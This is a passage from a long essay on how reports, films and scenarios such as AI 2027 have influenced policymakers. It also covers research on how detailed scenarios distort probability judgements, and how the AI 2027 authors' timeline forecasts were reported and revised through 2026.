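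The report was most successful where its recommendations matched what officials already wanted to do and where someone in the right office already knew the arguments, and so didn't need to read all 756 pages. The foundation Open Philanthropy helped put such people in those offices by funding the Georgetown think tank, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

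### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, chaired the report. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before one in India. Each edition summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work.

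Governments had ordered the official report, unlike *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, and received it just before their leaders met. But about two weeks after the first edition appeared, Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. By his own account, Vance had read *AI 2027* by late May, but nobody has said publicly whether he read any of the official report.

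The two official reports had very different purposes, which complicates the story's apparent advantage. Bengio's team had a mandate to summarise evidence and not to recommend policies, which is probably why so many governments could agree to sponsor the work. It also meant that officials received no proposals to adopt. It is hard to name a law or treaty that came from either edition. More likely, the work helps by giving officials from different countries the same account of the evidence to start from. The American commissioners' report was equally dry, but they attached draft legislation to it.

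### Films and a novel

Stories are better known than official reports for influencing presidents. People have credited two films and a novel with prompting a president to act, and a third film with changing Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons.

| President and story | What he asked, by later accounts | Work already under way | What he signed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *WarGames*, June 1983 | Whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers | A Pentagon computer security centre, set up in 1981 | A directive on computer security, September 1984 |
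| Reagan, *The Day After*, October 1983 | No question on record | Briefings on nuclear war, which he had requested in 1981 | Nothing with a clear link to the film |
| Clinton, *The Cobra Event*, early 1998 | Whether such an attack was plausible | A 1995 counterterrorism directive and training for city emergency crews | Two directives, May 1998 |
| Biden, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, 2023 | No question on record | An executive order on AI, already in preparation | That order, October 2023 |

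### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film reached Reagan through its co-writer Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans and had them to dinner parties when he was a child. Shortly before the release, Lasker recognised Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged a screening through her office. He told this story in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*.

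Reagan watched the film WarGames at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembered that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, because he had used the ring from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone, as the hero does in the film.

The following Wednesday, Reagan was meeting with his security advisers and 16 members of Congress about arms talks when he put down his notes and described the plot, according to Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

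Reagan did not mention this in his diary. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that weekend covers a memorial service, horse riding and a thunderstorm, and his entry for the Wednesday describes the meeting with Congress but not the film. The omission is only weak evidence against the story, because the diary is brief and Kaplan relied on interviews with participants as well as documents from the Reagan Library. But the dialogue comes from the memories of people who already knew the story had become famous.

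Vessey could answer within a week because the question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed that others could do the same to America. His friend Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who advised the government, had warned about the dangers of networked computers in 1967. Ware had also advised the writers of *WarGames*, and helped put the danger the president asked about in the film. When the writers asked whether an outsider could dial into NORAD's computer, he told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

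The government had plenty of other evidence. *American Cryptology Book IV*, an internal NSA history, describes a 1972 security test of a system that held intelligence databases. The testers broke in so thoroughly that someone at a distant terminal could take control of the whole system. The Pentagon's computer security centre opened in January 1981, more than two years before the film.

### From Reagan's question to the directive

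On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Kaplan presents it as the outcome of the memos and studies that the president's question set off, but the surviving papers describe a more ordinary process. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive, with a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, White House aide Kenneth deGraffenreid had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 Carter administration directive on protecting government communications. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after the screening, and worked from an NSA draft. The note doesn't mention the film or a question from the president.

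Unlike the Carter directive, the draft covered computers as well as communications. Reagan's question could explain the addition, but the NSA also had a reason to want it, because its powers would grow. The CIA objected, and its deputy director got computers removed from one version. In February 1984, however, a CIA official complained that a new NSA draft contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version", according to papers from the CIA (1983). The agencies fought over the matter for another six months, which suggests that Reagan's interest had not settled it.

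The NSA's history leaves the film out of its account of the directive. It attributes NSDD-145 to an unresolved dispute from the Carter years over which agency should be in charge, to Soviet spying on American communications, and to pressure from deGraffenreid and his colleagues. But the history is not entirely reliable about causes, since it also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring, which happened in 1985, after Reagan had signed the directive.

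Both accounts can be partly right. The film probably explains why the president took an interest in computer security in June 1983, and his interest may have helped deGraffenreid get his group together that August. But the NSA and its allies seem to have decided the directive's contents. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for securing government systems, with the power to approve all standards. It also continued programmes begun under Carter.

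Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, didn't want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that moved most of the NSA's authority over them to a civilian standards bureau. Staff who had a proposal ready may also have been waiting for a chance to expand their agency, and this proposal gave the NSA more power than Congress would accept.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that legislators also showed clips of *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984. Congress had a real case to consider too, because newspapers had reported in the summer of 1983 that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film helped people picture the crime, but the Milwaukee break-ins would probably have led to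 hearings anyway.

### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

*The Day After* is a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. He found it "very effective" and it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war." Because he wrote this down the same day, the evidence of his reaction is much better than for *WarGames*.

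That was already Reagan's policy, and by 18 November he was planning to use the film to defend it. George Shultz, the secretary of state, was going to appear on the same network right after the broadcast. In his diary, Reagan called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" but wrote that the administration was "going to take it over" and argue that it showed why existing policy had to continue. Although the film had upset him deeply, he drew the opposite lesson from the one he thought its makers intended.

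The same entry describes a briefing that day on America's plans for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". Reagan had asked for the briefing in October 1981, and the Joint Chiefs had been preparing it for two years. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes earlier briefings on the subject that his aides arranged around a 1982 exercise. One aide, Thomas Reed, thought it "absolutely essential" that the president understand the war plans. In this case, officials had answers ready before Reagan saw the film.

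Reagan became more conciliatory towards the Soviet Union soon afterwards, and some people give the film part of the credit. David Kirby, who studies how scientists use films to raise alarm, told MEL Magazine that it "supposedly" got Reagan thinking about more nuclear controls. But other events in the same few weeks could explain the change. Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* reports that on 18 November Reagan also learned that Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike during a recent military exercise. In his diary that day, he wondered how to reassure them without seeming soft. On 9 December, he had another "sobering" briefing, on Soviet plans for a long nuclear war. These events were so close together that nobody can say how much the film contributed.

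Weinberg, who watched many of the films with Reagan, denied that any of them changed Reagan's nuclear policy. He said Reagan had formed his views long before he saw them and watched films for entertainment. Weinberg was loyal to his old boss and might not have wanted to make him look impressionable, but the diary supports Weinberg on this point.

### *The Cobra Event* and *Mission: Impossible*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a lone terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Clinton read it within months, and reporters later learned that he had asked intelligence experts to assess whether it was credible. In April 1998 he discussed biological weapons with outside scientists at the White House. On 22 May he announced two directives, on terrorism and on protecting vital infrastructure, along with plans to stockpile medicines against a germ attack.

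This case probably best matches the popular version of the *WarGames* story, because Clinton asked about the book's central danger and announced measures against it within months. But officials had already done much of the work. After a Japanese cult killed commuters in Tokyo with nerve gas in March 1995, Clinton signed a directive that covered terrorism with such weapons, and Congress paid for training in American cities the next year. Richard Clarke, the White House official responsible for counterterrorism, had been pressing for more independently of the novel, and one of the 1998 directives gave him a new post as national coordinator. The novel may have made his case more urgent to the president.

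The evidence that a film influenced Biden's AI policy is weaker. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, and that if he hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The film, whose villain is an AI that has escaped human control, came out on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, when AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, officials announced that they were already developing an executive order. Biden signed it on 30 October.

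Reed was describing a president who was already concerned and had spent months talking to experts. He didn't claim that the film caused the order, although headlines linked the two. The film may have made Biden more impatient for a draft, but no account describes him asking for a particular provision because of it.

### Kennan's Long Telegram

Some readers have compared Aschenbrenner's essay to the Long Telegram, a message that George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent to Washington in February 1946. Kennan argued in about 5,000 words that the Soviet government was hostile by nature but would retreat when it met strong resistance. He used vivid language for a diplomatic cable, comparing world communism to a "malignant parasite which feeds only on diseased tissue".

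Kennan's Long Telegram went to officials who had asked for an explanation. The State Department wanted to know what lay behind recent Soviet behaviour, and the Treasury was puzzled that Moscow wouldn't join the new International Monetary Fund and World Bank. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, admired the telegram so much that he had copies sent throughout the government.

Kennan wrote in his memoirs that his message succeeded because of its timing. He thought the State Department would have disapproved of it six months earlier and found it redundant six months later. A former OpenAI researcher also credited timing for the success of *Situational Awareness*.

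The comparison is weaker for what happened next. No official is known to have circulated Aschenbrenner's essays as Forrestal circulated the telegram. The telegram gave officials a justification for a firmer policy that many of them already favoured, and in March 1947 Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. Kennan later regretted how others used his ideas, because he had wanted mainly political and economic resistance and thought Washington relied too much on military force. He couldn't control how the government used his argument, even though he had written it for the government and sent it through official channels.

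### Questions at the top and answers from below

*WarGames* and *The Cobra Event* suggest a pattern in which a story leads a president to ask a question, and a policy follows if officials have an answer ready. *The Day After* doesn't fit this pattern, because it moved Reagan but prompted no question on record, and the Biden film barely fits. With the Long Telegram, officials asked first and the vivid document was the answer. Neither the American commission nor Carter's 1977 directive on communications depended on a story.

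A ready answer is also easy to find in hindsight. Governments employ people to study almost every problem, so a historian who starts from a policy will usually find an office that had already proposed something like it. The pattern would be more convincing with examples of a president who asked about a film, learned that nobody had a plan and then dropped the subject. Such examples would be hard to find, because few people would remember the conversation or give interviews about it decades later.

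The whole collection of anecdotes has the same problem. The Reagans watched films with their staff at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, but people mostly retell the viewings that seem to have had consequences. In his diary for 20 November 1983, when about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, Reagan didn't mention the broadcast. He did mention watching the Errol Flynn film *Robin Hood* that afternoon, but nobody claims it led to a presidential directive. The surviving cases show that a story can prompt a president to ask questions, but not how often this happens.

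Vance's remark about *AI 2027* resembles the start of these cases, but no public account describes him asking an official whether the events in the scenario could really happen, as Reagan asked Vessey. There is therefore no known equivalent of Latham's reply.

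## How a detailed scenario affects judgements of probability

Reagan asked whether something like *WarGames* could really happen. Officials who have to choose among many possible dangers also need to know how likely each one is. A detailed scenario can mislead them, because every event a writer adds makes the whole story less probable but can make it more convincing.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability of a chain of events is the product of their conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each event given that the earlier ones have happened. For three events:

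P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Take an invented scenario in which eight events lead to superintelligence by a certain date. Suppose each event has an 85% chance once the ones before it have happened. A reader who checks the events one at a time will find all of them likely, and may conclude that the story is likely too. But the chance that all eight happen is only:

0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27, or 27%

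Critics of scenarios often stop there. But 27% is the probability of one route to superintelligence, and the same outcome can come by other routes. A rival company might succeed where the first one failed, for example, or a theft in the story might turn out to make no difference. If superintelligence still has a 20% chance whenever the chain breaks, its total probability is:

0.27 + (0.73 × 0.20) ≈ 0.42, or 42%

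If the chance of reaching the same ending by another route were 50% instead of 20%, the total would be 64%. A single story follows one route, so it gives readers almost no help in estimating that chance. It also doesn't show which details the ending depends on. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, but AI systems could acquire the wrong goals without any theft.

Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication. Someone who divides the story into 20 steps and gives each 85% gets a total below 4%, but later steps are often close to certain once the earlier ones have happened. For example, a company that has automated its programming will almost surely use the AI to speed up its research. Dividing the story into eight steps at 95% each gives a total of 66%.

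### Poland and the professional forecasters

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated it with a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. The great majority of respondents thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

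Their test of forecasters is more relevant to AI scenarios. In July 1982 they recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

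| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means. The flood estimates came from students, the others from the forecasters.)

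Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of high prices without a reminder. In another test, students ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as more likely when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. An added cause seems to influence readers most when it is plausible but they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

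They suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first, higher probability then raises their estimate of the second. A reader of *AI 2027* might make the same mistake. It is easy to believe that progress would speed up if AI systems did the research, and this could make the reader too confident in the separate claim that AI systems will be doing the research by 2027.

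The forecasters in the Poland experiment may have reasoned soundly. Each saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Poland was under martial law at the time, and the mention of an invasion may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked. If so, the other group's estimate was too low, and the extra detail was useful information. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from this reminder and how much from faulty reasoning.

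Later research confirms the fallacy but shows that it depends on the case. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment that Kahneman had run with one of his critics. It asked 1,032 people online to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. The critic had suspected that people misread "and", but a clearer wording gave almost the same result. The effect disappeared for a second character, James, the son of bohemian artists. On average, people estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

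Changing the question can also prevent most of the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when students first estimated how many were over 55. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports fewer errors on the Linda problem when people could earn a little money for a correct answer, and far fewer when they could discuss it in groups of three. An official who discusses a scenario with colleagues may therefore judge its probability better than one who reads it alone.

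### Imagining an event and listing its parts

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

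Carroll also asked some students to explain the result they imagined, but this made no further difference. The effect therefore seems to come more from how easily people can picture the event than from any reasons they think of.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects on both beliefs and behaviour in 1982. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes how people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Sherman and colleagues also found that imagining a disease could make it seem less likely if it was hard to picture. Superintelligence is hard to picture, so people who try to imagine it without a scenario writer's description may conclude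 that it won't happen.

Tversky and Koehler studied a different kind of detail in *Support Theory (1994)*. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, according to how much evidence each description brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Here *s* is the strength of the evidence a person can think of. Suppose a reader can think of 2 units of evidence that AI will cause a disaster by 2035 and 8 units that it won't, which gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The writer then replaces "a disaster" with "a cyberattack on hospitals, an engineered disease, a war or any other disaster". If the list brings 4 units to mind, the probability rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. Listing the ways in which things could go well would lower it instead. (The numbers are invented.)

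Listing the different ways an event could happen, joined by "or", doesn't change its true probability, but adding further events joined by "and" lowers it. Scenario writers mostly add events, but readers may also treat the story as an example of a broader danger. The story can then affect how they judge that danger in the same way as an alternative on a list.

Unpacking an event, or listing the ways it could happen, doesn't always make it seem more likely. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples had no effect and listing unusual ones made the event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that more detail often lowered estimates, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. The extra detail made the event harder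 to take in, and people took this as a sign that it was unlikely. So a reader who finds the bioweapon in the racing branch of *AI 2027* far-fetched might think extinction less likely than someone who has only read that AI could be dangerous.

### One scenario or several

Companies and governments that plan with scenarios usually write several, partly to stop planners from becoming too sure of one future. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) suggested that this works because detailed stories make unlikely futures seem more believable than they should, which offsets people's overconfidence. In the paper's experiments, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, but there was no control group.

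Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did include people who read no scenario, and got a different result. Their 186 participants read no scenario, one scenario or two, then made forecasts for the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

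Experts reacted differently from students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops on American freight transport for company executives and government planners. Each participant studied one scenario of the next 30 years, judged a list of roads, railways and other projects, and then heard how the projects fared in the other scenarios. At a workshop for a port, about 70% of individual judgements changed by the end of the day, but average confidence was 0.81 both before and after. After reading a single scenario, experts came to favour the projects that would be useful in the future it described. After comparing several scenarios, they preferred more flexible ways of investing. These workshops had no control group either, but they are the closest of these experiments to an official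 reading *AI 2027*.

Reading several scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast the next week's demand from graphs of past sales. The researchers had set average demand at 125 units. Students who saw only the graphs were off by about 17 units. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario were off by 23 or 24, and were just as overconfident. They seemed to favour whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and to discount the other. A politician who has just seen an impressive new AI model might likewise favour a scenario of rapid progress and discount a slower one.

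The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts on politics work through scenarios in which Canada broke up or held together. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards they added up to 158% on average. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened. Open-minded specialists on the subject were the worst affected, even though open-minded experts generally made better predictions in Tetlock's research.

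Reading several scenarios therefore does not reliably reduce overconfidence. It may help people make more flexible plans, but it can also lead them to slightly overestimate the probability of each scenario.

### The case for detail

A writer who has to say what happens each month will notice contradictions that a summary can hide. A report can recommend that the United States slow down for several years and also warn that China is only months behind, without explaining how both can work. The writer of a dated scenario has to decide what China does during the pause. The *AI 2027* team had this problem when it tried to write a longer slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that "painting the whole picture" helped them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

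Detail also makes forecasts possible to check. In 2030, people will be able to check whether a company automated its programming in early 2027, but not whether a prediction that "AI will soon transform society" was wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this as a reason for making concrete predictions and for asking people who disagree to do so publicly. Tversky and Kahneman similarly noted that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but may be more useful. They suggested that a statement's value depends on how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true.

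Even a scenario with checkable details is hard to score for accuracy. After a few years, some details will have come true and others won't have, and supporters and critics can each cite the ones that suit them. A scenario can be scored fairly only if its writers say in advance which details matter most and how probable they are. The numerical forecasts published with *AI 2027* are better suited to this kind of scoring than its plot.

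People also neglect dangers they can't picture. Someone who has never imagined how an AI company could lose control of its models may put the chance near zero without having considered any evidence. A scenario that raises this person's estimate could make it more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they thought that using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities could be "highly misleading".

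The people who write the scenario get most of these benefits. They see the discarded drafts, the contradictions and the places where the story could easily have gone another way. Readers get a version with the contradictions removed, and its coherence makes it more persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive. The guesses make the case sound stronger, although each one can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

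### How well the caveats and endings protect a hurried reader

In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and call predicting superhuman AI an "impossible" task, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They also planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Someone who reads these notes and the forecasts has good reason not to take the plot literally.

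A hurried reader could easily skip the introduction, or get the story from an aide or a video. The caveats also contain no probability for the plot as a whole, and "one of many possible futures" could describe a story with a 1% or a 40% chance. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a more specific note about the year 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings", but Vance had said six months earlier that he had read the scenario.

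The two endings protect readers even less. They show that the outcome isn't fixed, but in both, OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and superintelligence follows. A reader comparing them will think about whether to slow down, and may not ask whether AI will have advanced that far by then. A third branch in which progress stalled in 2026 would have raised that question.

Reading opposite endings may also make readers more certain about each one. In two experiments on product demand and share prices, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting (2019)* found that people who saw both a best-case and a worst-case scenario made more extreme forecasts for each than people who saw only one, and were more confident in them. If readers of *AI 2027* react similarly, they may come to believe that racing would almost certainly lead to death and that a few months' delay would almost certainly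 lead to safety, though the scenario's authors believed neither.

A sentence at the top of each chapter could help a hurried reader more than another ending would. It might say, for example, in how many of 100 futures the authors consider possible a company automates its programming by this date. Counting cases helped students avoid the conjunction fallacy in the heart attack questions, though nobody seems to have tested it on readers of an AI scenario. Such a sentence would also have put the authors' doubts about the date inside the story, where someone retelling it would be more likely to notice them.

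## How a range of dates was reduced to the year 2027

People who retold *AI 2027* mostly took its date from the title. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. They had built the story around 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, even though they thought the later years combined were more likely.

### The most likely year and the middle year

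Here is an invented forecast for an AI milestone:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 25% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 33% |
| Running total | 10% | 35% | 49% | 59% | 67% | 100% |

The mode, or the single year with the highest probability, is 2027. (The last column has a higher figure, but it covers many years.) The median, or the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2029. The forecast is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of late dates. The forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 65% chance the milestone comes later.

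If progress is slower than expected and the forecaster shifts every probability one year later, the mode moves from 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2029 to 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a three-year delay, although the forecast moved by only one year.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before the release, he moved it to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The story was nearly finished by then. Lifland's medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Both men used the strict definition of AGI.

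Alexander was open about this on launch day, subtitling his announcement on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of AI moving at least that quickly. That figure, which an official could have used, appeared on Alexander's blog but not in the story.

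The team was also sometimes loose about the distinction between the median and the mode. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to depict the timeline they thought most likely, whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

### Headlines and the clarification

The New York Times ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* described the scenario's title as a clear message that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued. So when Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what", and some readers felt misled.

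On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction. They wrote that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built", and that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" while their medians were "somewhat longer".

The note did not prevent the next misunderstanding. The team released a new forecasting model at the end of December, and in January several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but the text more carefully explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess about when AI would achieve "fully autonomous coding". In the scenario, humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

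The AI Futures Project complained about similar articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others compared its old mode with a new figure based on medians, or presented a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's. The two men's medians for AGI were about four years apart that January, so confusing them could make the delay look much longer than it was. The team accepted part of the blame for not reporting its old medians "very prominently". According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

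### The published dates

The table shows how the authors' forecasts changed. The dates are medians except in the last two rows.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
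| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | (same range) |

The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are both distinct from superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

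The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that the medians moved about a year and a half earlier. That change reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast since April 2025. He was particularly impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced that to one year.

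The later forecasts also rest on a slightly different assumption. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasts since August 2026 have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not agreed whether to allow for governments slowing it down. If a government does slow AI down, the newer dates could pass without proving the forecasters wrong.

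### Krishnan and Marcus

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, had rejected short timelines before the argument in November 2025. That summer he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025) quotes the post and replies to it. The only evidence Mowshowitz could find for Krishnan's claim was GPT-5, an OpenAI model that had disappointed many users that August. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but wrong for the longer periods that matter to policy.

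GPT-5 was weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which had predicted roughly this kind of disappointing product for the summer of 2025. Its chapter on the middle of that year, "Stumbling Agents," describes AI products that are impressive in theory and unreliable in practice.

Krishnan's complaint about *AI 2027* itself came in November, after Kokotajlo's post. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and a longtime critic of AI companies, described Krishnan in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* as angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and he now argued that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He thought the White House took its cues from the podcasts that had promoted the scenario, and he complained that they had refused to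 let him respond.

Marcus was right that many people had taken the date too literally, but his claim that an entire national policy was built on the scenario is much too strong. He names no decision that depended on it. The White House adviser he cites had been calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction since the summer, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim.

Marcus also exaggerated the retreat. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and that it was not coming in Trump's second term. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, which means close to even odds of AGI this decade and leaves a substantial chance of it before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Mowshowitz reported Marcus's estimate as 8 to 15 years, or roughly 2033 to 2040, a range that included Lifland's median that November of 2035. The two sides disagreed more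 about whether a serious chance of an early date should affect policy now than about the dates themselves.

### The shortening of November 2026

A year after Kokotajlo's post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) revised the forecast again. It said that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Its main evidence was a report on Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier.

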